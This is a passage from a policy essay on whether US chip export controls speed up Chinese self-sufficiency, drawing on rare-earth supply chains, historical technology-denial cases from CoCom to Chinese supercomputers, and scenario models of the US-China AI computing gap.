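But the effort grew much faster afterwards. The IEA counts about $65 billion in public finance commitments by advanced economies in 2025, more than four times as much as in 2023, though governments have paid out much less than they promised. In July 2025 the US Defense Department bought $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which now owns Mountain Pass. It also guaranteed the company $110 a kilogram for two important magnet metals for ten years, when the price in China was $88. In 2026 Trump announced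 a $12 billion public-private plan to stockpile minerals, according to Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Highlights Strengthening Rare Earth Supply Chains* (2026).

Private investors have been less enthusiastic than governments. Overall investment in critical minerals fell by 9% in 2025, mostly because companies cut back on battery metals. Rising demand for electric cars would have caused some growth in rare earths even without the controls. The controls therefore explain much of the new public funding but only some of the new mines.

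Production outside China has barely begun to increase. The United States mined almost 13% of the world's rare earths in 2025. MP Materials stopped sending its ore to China that April but could still process only about half of what it mined. New refineries in the United States and higher production in Malaysia have slightly reduced China's share of rare-earth refining. Korea Zinc is building a $7.4 billion smelter in Tennessee with US government money. The smelter, which will refine germanium, should enter full construction in 2027 and start up in stages from 2029.

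Europe is further behind. The EU aims by 2030 to refine 40% of the strategic materials it uses and has named 60 priority projects, but the European Court of Auditors found in 2026 that the EU's attempts to diversify imports had not produced "tangible results".

The IEA expects existing producers outside China, including their planned expansions, to meet about half of non-Chinese demand for mined magnet rare earths in 2035, a quarter of demand for refined ones and less than a fifth of demand for magnets. If companies build every new project they have announced, mines outside China could produce more than 50,000 tonnes a year by 2035, but refineries would handle less than 40,000 tonnes and magnet plants about 18,000. The West could then still have to send much of its ore to China for processing.

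Stockpiles could help sooner. The IEA puts the net cost of storing a year's worth of magnet rare-earth imports at only about $200 million. But Beijing denies licences to buyers it suspects of hoarding, and it generally limits the few European companies with long-term licences to their average purchases of the previous three years. Washington did less to prevent stockpiling of high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies had time to build up before the ban.

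### How long the leverage lasts

RSIS calls China's mineral leverage "self-eroding" because each use of it prompts other countries to look for alternatives. The erosion can be very slow, judging by Japan, whose dependence on China fell by about two percentage points a year. By comparison, Chinese chip toolmakers seem to have gained 20 points or more of their home market in the three years after October 2022. Yet etching a modern chip is much harder than refining rare earths, an old technology that Western companies once led.

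Money and customers probably explain much of the difference. Chinese toolmakers can sell to foundries that spend tens of billions of dollars a year, while rare earths are a small market in which Chinese companies can undercut any newcomer. The IEA estimates that building enough supply outside China would take about $60 billion over ten years, which is less than the Big Fund has raised for Chinese chips. Governments could afford that, but private companies would be unwise to invest it without protection from the next fall in prices.

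A supplier that restricts exports and then eases the restrictions may keep its leverage longer than one that cuts off supply for good. China resumed sales after 2010, and most buyers outside Japan lost interest in alternatives. Teer thinks Beijing let exports recover in late 2025, though at lower volumes, to avoid an all-out Western effort to develop them.

When Washington allowed chip sales to China again, Beijing kept most of the chips out. The price guarantee for MP Materials serves a similar purpose, because it keeps an American producer in business even if Chinese metal becomes cheap and plentiful again. The guarantee runs until 2035, when the IEA projects that countries outside China will still have too few refineries and magnet plants.

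## Earlier cases of technology denial

Western efforts to replace Chinese rare earths are too recent to judge, but the outcomes of older cases of denial are known. In four of them, a government cut off, or was accused of cutting off, a technology that a rival needed: computers for the Soviet bloc, nuclear help for China, satellite navigation for the Chinese military, and Intel processors for Chinese supercomputers. Each rival eventually built its own version, but it is not clear in any of the four cases that the denial was the main reason.

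### Soviet computers under CoCom

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up CoCom, a committee to coordinate their controls on exports to the Soviet bloc. It lasted 45 years and had 17 member states. Computers were among its main targets, but enforcement was poor. No treaty bound the members, and only the United States controlled re-exports, as Galeev and Sastry recount in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*.

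In 1966 Soviet planners decided to abandon domestic computer designs and copy IBM's System/360, a family of compatible machines introduced two years earlier, according to *RYAD*, a post on a computing forum. A copy could run the large library of programs already written for IBM's machines. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* dates the announcement of the project, called Ryad, to 1967. The plan was to have 35,000 Ryads running across the Warsaw Pact by 1980, according to The Digital Antiquarian's *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017).

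Soviet agencies also smuggled in Western computers but often wasted them. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, arms plants, the state tourism company and the Soviet Olympic Committee all competing for the same IBM machine. Smuggling worked better for specific military needs. In the early 1980s a Japanese and a Norwegian company sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled machine tools that made its submarines quieter.

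By the end of the Cold War, the Soviet computer industry was still well behind the West, and its machines were rarely exported even within the Eastern bloc. It is hard to say how much of this the controls caused, because they were in force almost from the start of the computer age and there is no earlier trend to compare with. Cappiello (2010), in *Minding the Gap*, argues that changes in the controls led to changes in Soviet policy, so Moscow was at least paying attention to what it could buy. With free access, the Soviet Union would have had better computers, but its economy wasted so many of the machines it did get that it would probably have stayed behind anyway.

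### Soviet nuclear help for China

In October 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to help China build a complete nuclear weapons industry and to supply a teaching model of an atomic bomb, with blueprints. Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, think the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was repaying Mao Zedong for support in a power struggle in Moscow. Khrushchev came to regret the deal after China shelled an island off Taiwan in 1958 without consulting him. On 20 June 1959 Moscow wrote that it would hold back the model, citing talks with the West on a nuclear test ban. By late August 1960 all the Soviet nuclear specialists had gone home.

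Only nine of the 30 nuclear projects that Moscow had promised to help build were complete that September, and another nine had to shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. China code-named its first bomb "596", after the year and month of the letter. In July 1959 Premier Zhou Enlai said that China would start from the beginning and develop a bomb in eight years. It tested one on 16 October 1964, after a little over five years.

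Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the earlier Soviet aid, so this is a less clear case of denial backfiring than it first appears. They think the withdrawal slowed the programme and may have strengthened Mao's determination. But he was already determined in June 1958, while the Soviets were still helping, when he told military leaders that China could make atomic bombs, hydrogen bombs and intercontinental missiles within ten years.

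In its letter, Moscow said that China would need at least two more years to produce the material for a bomb, which implies a test no earlier than mid-1961. If so, the withdrawal delayed China's test by at most about three years and four months. But Moscow was arguing that its decision would do no harm, so it had reason to exaggerate how long China would need anyway, and the true delay could have been longer.

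A Soviet diplomat in Beijing later called the decision a "blunder" because it came too late to stop the bomb and left Moscow without leverage. Chipmaking tools present a similar problem because ASML's machines stay in Chinese factories after sales stop, although they still need servicing.

### BeiDou

China's satellite navigation system, BeiDou, is the weakest of the four cases of denial. The American GPS has long been open to civilian users worldwide, but until May 2000 the US government deliberately made the public signal too inaccurate for military use. During the 1996 Taiwan Strait crisis, the Chinese military lost track of some missiles it had fired and blamed a disruption to GPS. A retired Chinese officer told the *South China Morning Post* that this "unforgettable humiliation" had prompted China to build its own system (Chan, in *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS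 equivalent*).

Sewall, Vandenberg and Malden (2023), in *China's BeiDou*, describe that disruption only as alleged. They also date China's work on satellite navigation to the 1980s and say that American precision bombing in the 1991 Gulf War had already convinced Chinese strategists of its importance. China launched its first BeiDou satellites in 2000, covered the Asia-Pacific region by 2012 and achieved global coverage in 2020, 24 years after the crisis. China also drew on foreign technology. Dinerman, in *Galileo gets a Chinese overlay*, reported an apparent deal to buy Swiss atomic clocks for BeiDou's second generation.

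The system works very well. When Sewall and colleagues wrote, it had 45 working satellites to America's 31, and its satellites were visible more often than GPS satellites in 130 of 195 countries. China's satellite navigation industry grew from $11.8 billion in 2012 to $68.3 billion in 2021, but that total includes the kind of chips and software that Chinese companies could have sold for use with GPS.

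China would almost certainly have built BeiDou anyway. Russia and the European Union also have global satellite navigation systems, and Japan and India have regional ones (NDU Press, 2022). The Europeans and the Japanese built theirs even though they are American allies and had not been cut off from GPS.

Washington stopped degrading the public GPS signal in the year of the first BeiDou launches, but China kept building BeiDou for another twenty years despite the better access. This fits Waltz's power-based theory, as does Beijing's refusal of Nvidia's chips. It is only a weak test of Walt's theory, because China could still lose GPS in a war with the United States.

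### Intel processors and Sunway TaihuLight

In August 2014 the US Commerce Department told Intel it needed a licence to supply processors for certain Chinese supercomputers, and then refused to grant one, as Intel confirmed to The Register (2015). The refusal blocked a plan to double the size of Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest computer, during 2015 (TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel with a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China*). In February 2015 the department added four organisations behind the Tianhe supercomputers to the Entity List.

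In June 2016 Sunway TaihuLight, a new Chinese machine with Chinese processors, took first place. It scored 93 petaflops (quadrillions of calculations a second), nearly three times Tianhe-2's score. The refusal cannot be the main explanation for TaihuLight, though people often cite the machine as proof that the refusal backfired. A different group had been developing its ShenWei processors since at least 2006, according to insideHPC's *China Leads TOP500 with Home-grown Technology* (2016), and had already used them in a supercomputer in 2011. Washington listed the institute behind the processors only after listing Huawei in 2019.

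Tianhe-2 is the better test because the refusal affected it. Its builders replaced Intel's accelerators with Chinese ones, and the upgraded machine entered the rankings in 2018 with a peak speed of about 100 petaflops, close to the planned 110. On this evidence, the refusal led to a Chinese substitute and delayed the upgrade by about three years.

TaihuLight was also less useful than one would expect from its ranking. Dongarra reports in *International HPC Activities* that its processor could do 22 calculations in the time it took to fetch one byte from memory, compared with about 7 for an Intel rival. On a test that depends heavily on memory, the machine reached only 0.3% of its peak speed. Ten people had to expand one existing program from 20,000 lines of code to 100,000 to make it run well.

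The refusal probably had more influence on later machines. Dongarra describes the Chinese attitude afterwards as "anything but from the US", and the next five-year plan called for a much faster computer without American chips. By June 2026 a supercomputer in Shenzhen, LineShine, had scored 2.198 exaflops (1 exaflop is 1,000 petaflops), against 1.809 for the leading American machine, El Capitan (Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*). Work on LineShine's hardware began in 2023, after the October 2022 controls. The report does not identify the factory or manufacturing process used for its processors, so it is hard to know how much foreign technology went into them.

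LineShine adds little to China's AI computing power. At the precision commonly used for AI, its peak speed is about 11 exaflops, roughly equal to 11,000 of Nvidia's H100s. That is a little over 1% of what Huawei is expected to produce in 2026.

### Fixed and moving targets

| Case | Programme began | Denial | Result | Probable result without denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet computers | Ryad announced in 1967 | From 1949 | IBM copies that stayed behind the West | Better computers, but still behind |
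| Chinese atomic bomb | Mid-1950s | 1959–60 | Test in 1964 | Test perhaps up to three years earlier |
| BeiDou | 1980s | Alleged, 1996 | Regional service in 2012, global in 2020 | Much the same |
| Chinese supercomputers | 2006 or earlier | 2014–15 | TaihuLight in 2016, Tianhe-2 upgrade in 2018 | TaihuLight the same, upgrade about three years earlier |

The three Chinese successes were state projects with clear goals, and the bomb project's goal was the most stable. Moscow let its specialists teach only a 1951 design, and Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who led China's weapons programme, complained that the Soviets wanted China to copy outdated equipment. But an older bomb can still deter an enemy, whereas a Soviet copy of a 1964 IBM computer was much less useful once IBM had released something better.

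The state was also the main customer for these projects and could accept high costs. Foundries, by contrast, have to make millions of chips at a price companies will pay, and then do it again for the next generation.

The Soviet Union's own record suggests that this pattern reflects the kind of project more than the country, even though all the successes are Chinese and the failure is Soviet. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and developed a satellite navigation system, but it never caught up in computers.

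Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery during the first industrial revolution is a better counterexample. It protected a broad commercial industry, and Del Sozzo and colleagues call it wholly unsuccessful at keeping the technology from American and European rivals. They conclude that the performance gap created by today's chip controls is unlikely to last long either. But the Soviet lag in computing lasted for decades, and if the Gillis are right that complex technology is hard to imitate, the spread of textile machinery is a poor guide to how easily rivals can copy lithography machines.

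If the pattern holds, the controls are least suited to the purpose US officials mention most often, keeping advanced computing out of Chinese weapons programmes. A weapons laboratory may need only one very good computer, and a government willing to pay almost any price can build, buy or smuggle one. Limiting the computing power available to a whole economy looks easier.

### The failures nobody remembers

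These four cases cannot show how often denial produces a self-sufficient rival. Writers on export controls remember the Chinese bomb and TaihuLight because they succeeded, and a programme that spent ten years failing to copy a foreign machine tool is unlikely to be well known.

The bias can be large. Suppose governments denied a technology 20 times and the target country built a good substitute in 4 of those cases. If historians remember all 4 successes but only 2 of the 16 failures, substitution appears to succeed 67% of the time, when the true rate is 20%. Smuggling creates another gap in the record, because a country that smuggles in what it needs has no reason to build a substitute or to tell anyone.

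A real estimate would start from a complete list of denied goods and follow each one, regardless of the outcome. CoCom's lists are a possible source, but they would be difficult to use. The early lists included typewriters, and a count that gave typewriters the same weight as computers would be of little use for understanding chips.

### China today and the Soviet Union

China is in a much stronger position than the Soviet Union was. Its companies bought about two million AI accelerators in the first half of 2026 and sell chips abroad, which gives Chinese manufacturers revenue and practice that Soviet computer makers never had. China can also recruit experienced engineers from companies such as TSMC and ASML. Galeev and Sastry note that the Soviet Union got very few such engineers.

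Chinese factories still buy most of their chipmaking equipment abroad, which is another large difference from the Soviet case. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* rejects the Cold War analogy partly for this reason. American trade with the Soviet Union consisted largely of grain, which made technology controls easier to enforce, whereas chip supply chains now cross many borders. Because China can still buy foreign equipment, its progress so far is weak evidence of how it would cope with a complete embargo. If the United States and its allies stopped selling and servicing the machines, China's position would become more like the Soviet one.

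China also has private and partly private companies that compete for customers. A Chinese foundry can drop a toolmaker whose machines ruin its wafers, while a Soviet factory usually had to take what planners assigned to it. China still has some Soviet-style waste, though. Galeev and Sastry compare the way Chinese companies and local governments have stockpiled AI chips to the Soviet scramble for IBM machines.

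China's task is harder in one respect because the frontier is moving so fast. If the world's AI computing capacity kept growing about 3.3-fold a year, a three-year delay like the one to Tianhe-2 would mean that capacity had grown to about 36 times its level at the start of the denial by the time a Chinese substitute arrived.

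## Scenario models and the value of delay

A three-year delay would help Washington a lot if AI transformed the balance of power in those years, but much less if China ended them with a stronger chip industry. Two recent models compare outcomes under different controls, but neither seems to include the possibility that the controls themselves speed up Chinese chipmaking.

### Rhodium Group's scenarios

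On 2 December 2026, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds of Rhodium Group projected the American lead in AI computing power through 2030. They compared the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese companies, including what they rent.

In the first scenario, Trump takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent American computing power, but only through the big US cloud companies. In the second, Washington strictly enforces its limits on rental and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Each scenario has two versions, one with weak growth in Chinese chip production and one with strong growth. The percentages in brackets express each lead as the ratio of Chinese to American computing power.

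| Scenario | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030, weak Chinese growth | US lead in 2030, strong Chinese growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional approach | 7 times (14%) | 5 times (20%) | 3 times (33%) |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times (8%) | 17 times (6%) | 5 times (20%) |

Under strict enforcement, China's own output becomes the deciding variable by 2030, so it matters whether enforcement would itself raise that output. Goujon and Reynolds treat Chinese growth as a separate assumption, and their figures suggest they used the same two growth paths in both scenarios. Strong growth adds computing power equal to about 13% of the American total under the transactional approach and about 14% under strict enforcement. If they had let the controls stimulate Chinese chipmaking, the difference would probably be bigger. This is only an inference, because they round the leads to whole numbers.

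Even if strict enforcement made strong Chinese growth certain when it would otherwise have been impossible, the United States would have 5 times China's computing power in 2030, the same lead as under a transactional approach with weak growth. Its lead in 2027 would have been larger than under the transactional approach. If strict enforcement raised the chance of strong growth from 25% to 75%, China would on average have about 16% of American computing power in 2030, compared with 23% under the transactional approach.

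These figures favour strict enforcement, but they stop in 2030. If China reached 20% with its own chips, it could keep expanding, whereas if it reached 20% under the transactional approach, it would get most of its computing power from foreign suppliers, and Washington could still cut much of that off. A harmful effect of the controls might therefore appear only after 2030.

Strong Chinese growth would also require a sharp change in the current trend. CFR expects Huawei's computing output to fall to 2% of Nvidia's in 2027, even if Huawei makes four million chips that year, because Nvidia's output is growing faster. To reach 20% of American computing power by 2030, Chinese manufacturers would probably have to increase their output faster than Nvidia for several years.

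Strict enforcement may be just as hard to achieve. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source of diverted chips is re-export from the United States, and point out that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the country and use it from abroad. The transactional scenario has a different weakness, since it depends on Beijing letting Chinese companies rent. Beijing might allow renting more readily than imports, because it wanted ByteDance and Tencent to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland.

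Goujon and Reynolds think the most likely outcome is a muddled path between the two scenarios. That could combine the disadvantages of both, because Beijing would still have reason to fear a cut-off while Chinese companies kept getting American chips.

### ITIF's model of lost sales

*Decoupling Risks*, a report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), estimates what American chipmakers would lose if they could sell nothing to China. ITIF is a Washington think tank whose funders have included large technology companies, and it took much of its data from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group. The results are useful to chipmakers that want to keep selling to China, but ITIF does not oppose slowing China down. Another ITIF report, *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 2* (Atkinson, Balbontin and colleagues, 2026), makes more than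 100 recommendations for slowing China and protecting the West.

American companies sold China about $77 billion of chips in 2024, half of what it bought. In ITIF's model, they lose all of these sales in the first year, and other countries' companies take them over in proportion to their world market shares in 2022. South Korean companies gain $21 billion and Chinese companies only $9 billion. ITIF assumes that American chipmakers keep spending 17.7% of their revenue on research, so their research budgets fall by about $14 billion, or a quarter. After five years, American companies have 38% of the world market instead of 48%, and Chinese companies have 7.5% instead of 6.3%.

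ITIF acknowledges that the actual controls are much narrower. In its mildest case, meant to represent the Entity List, American companies lose about $8 billion in sales and a little over $1 billion in research spending.

The model also assumes that Washington does not use the foreign direct product rule, so foreign companies can freely replace American suppliers. But Washington has applied that rule to advanced chips since 2022. Also, no European or Japanese company sells a close substitute for Nvidia's best accelerators, so China would go without many of the chips that the model assumes it would buy elsewhere.

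Because the model fixes market shares, it cannot test ITIF's claim, in a commentary on the H20 ban, that blocking sales "accelerates China's efforts to build a self-sufficient chip industry" (ITIF, 2025). Chinese companies pick up only 12% of the lost sales in the model because ITIF gives them no way to improve faster when American competitors leave. Market shares can also go out of date quickly. The model has Chinese memory makers gaining $0.8 billion in the first year, but CXMT alone took in more than twenty times that in a single quarter during the memory shortage.

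ITIF also assumes that American companies cannot sell the chips to anyone else. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, replies that AI chips are scarce, so each one that goes to China is one fewer for American companies and their allies. This objection is strong for accelerators while the shortage lasts, since Nvidia already earns almost all its data centre revenue outside China. It is weaker for toolmakers and sellers of ordinary chips, who may not have other customers waiting.

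Evidence is mixed on whether lost sales reduce American innovation. The New York Fed study points to lasting losses for suppliers, but a 2024 CSIS study cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) found no negative effect on innovation at thirty companies.

### How the threat of an embargo encourages home production

Economists have considered for decades why a country might make goods that it could import more cheaply. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) cites a 1979 paper by Arad and Hillman, *Embargo threat, learning and departure from comparative advantage*, whose title includes the two main reasons, the threat of an embargo and learning. A small example with invented numbers shows how the two can work together.

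A country needs a batch of chips this year and another next year. A batch costs 10 to import. Making one at home costs 14 this year, and 11 next year if engineers practiced this year. If the supplier imposes an embargo next year and the country has had no practice, it goes without chips and loses 30.

Making the first batch at home costs the country an extra 4, but saves it 19 if the embargo comes, because the country then makes chips for 11 instead of losing 30. Home production is therefore worthwhile if the chance of an embargo is above 4/19, or about 21%.

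In this example the threat leads the country to build before any embargo, much as Yangtze Memory began removing American technology in 2019. Renewed sales stop the building only if they bring the expected risk back below 21%. Once the risk is well above that level, further threats make little difference. If Beijing had reached that point before October 2022, as the US official who called it "already an eleven" implied, tighter controls would add little to the state's effort. They could still affect companies that had felt safe renting Nvidia chips abroad.

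A modeller could add this effect to Rhodium Group's scenarios by making Chinese production depend on how likely Chinese companies think a cut-off is. The hard part would be estimating how strongly they respond.

### If the next few years decide the balance

The case for accepting a stronger rival later rests largely on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. According to Rhodium Group, the central dispute is whether full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human help, would give the leader a decisive advantage or take effect gradually. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a belief among strategic planners that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, will "usher in the hundred-year dynasty". If that belief is correct, what China can make in 2035 will matter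 little.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the most detailed case for tight controls. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these controls because it sells models that compete with Chinese ones. The company expects transformative AI by 2028 and thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing loopholes on chips and stopping distillation. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy likewise see a "narrow window" for democracies to pull ahead in *The Compute Coalition* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper.

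Anthropic argues that an advantage in computing power compounds. A lab with more chips can run more experiments, find better training methods and then use its improved models to speed up the next round of research. Anthropic says that finding efficient methods takes a lot of computing power too, so efficiency cannot replace chips. This is its reply to those who think scarcity makes Chinese engineers more inventive. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes how DeepSeek's efficient models encouraged that view.

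Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, roughly estimates how much more computing power speeds up AI research. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks might make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The gain in speed is smaller than the difference in computing power because researchers cannot run every experiment at once. If the same relationship holds at other ratios, halving a Chinese lab's computing power would slow its research by about 30%, so a year's work would take about 17 months.

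That delay would be useful only if the lab relied on its own research. Parrack warns that the American lead is "functionally illusory" if China can steal model weights, distil American models or copy their makers' secrets. In that case, chip controls alone would achieve far less than Anthropic hopes, which is why it also wants action against distillation.

Anthropic doubts that controls do much to speed up Chinese chipmaking, because the main state programmes predate the controls and Chinese companies still lack high-bandwidth memory. This argument is fairly convincing for AI accelerators, but much less so for etching and deposition tools.

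### If the effects spread gradually

Wessner thinks controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and recommends combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation. In an earlier CSIS article, Wessner, Shivakumar and Howell called the controls "at best a short-term palliative" and argued that they work only while the United States and its allies have technology that China needs. If Chinese researchers found a different route, for instance with carbon nanotubes or other new materials, denying them today's machines would no longer matter. However, such laboratory results often take many years to reach a factory, and some never do.

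CSIS researchers do not all agree. Emily Harding, one of them, said in November 2026 that some policymakers felt misled by the claim that selling chips would hold back China's industry, according to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026).

In the gradual view, countries gain power by using AI widely over many years, not by reaching one threshold first. Featherston (2026), in *Tech Edge*, says winning the technology race "is not about any single breakthrough". Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers are competing in other ways, partly because of their constraints and partly because of Beijing's priorities. Anthropic partly accepts the gradual view, saying that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster at home and selling cheap AI abroad.

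A temporary delay is worth less in such a world, and a stronger Chinese chip industry could disadvantage the United States for decades. Past cases give this worry some support. A study by CISSM (2023), a research centre at the University of Maryland, found that denying sensitive technology had slowed determined states but rarely stopped them, and had spurred them to develop their own.

Supporters of the controls can fairly reply that gradual change makes delay less urgent but does not show that the controls strengthen China in the long run. If China would have built the same industry anyway, the controls still leave it with less computing power for some years, and the main cost is lost American sales. If computing power also adds to the number of AI workers a country can use, as Parrack argues, a lead is valuable every year, even without a decisive moment.

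### What each verdict assumes

A simple calculation connects the timing of AI to the timing of a Chinese recovery. It assumes that a decisive moment has the same chance of arriving each year, that having more computing power matters equally whenever that moment comes, and that the controls weaken China until some crossover date and strengthen it afterwards. In the earlier invented example, with a crossover after about 5.2 years, the decisive moment would probably come before the crossover if its annual chance were above about 12%. With a crossover after ten years, an annual chance of 7% would be enough.

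Anthropic's expectation of transformative AI by 2028 implies a chance well above either figure. Only an even chance of a decisive moment within 25 years works out to about 3% a year, and someone who holds that view should oppose the controls if they accept the ten-year crossover. If China never crosses over, they have no such reason to oppose the controls, however slowly AI develops.

| View | When a lead matters most | Effect of controls on Chinese chipmaking | Evidence that would weaken the view |
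|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: tighten controls | Before or around 2028 | Small | Chinese labs keep pace by copying American models |
| Jensen Huang: sell more | AI develops gradually | They speed it up, while sales keep China dependent | Beijing limits imports even when sales are legal |
| Wessner: controls only delay | Over the long run | They speed it up | Chinese lithography and memory stay far behind for another decade |
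| ITIF: keep controls to a minimum | Over the long run, through research budgets | They speed it up, though its model omits this | American companies sell the same chips elsewhere |

Beijing's restrictions on the H200 are already some evidence against Huang's position. Evidence for and against the other positions will take longer to emerge.

The value of a delay also depends on what the United States does with it. Wessner would use the time to strengthen research and industry at home, while Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that only a coalition of allies can match China's scale. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and other supporters of tight controls argue that self-improving AI may be dangerous enough that the United States should slow its own development, but only if China slows down too. Under that plan, the United States would use some of the lead created by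 the controls to make AI safer, and the gap between American and Chinese models might not widen at all.
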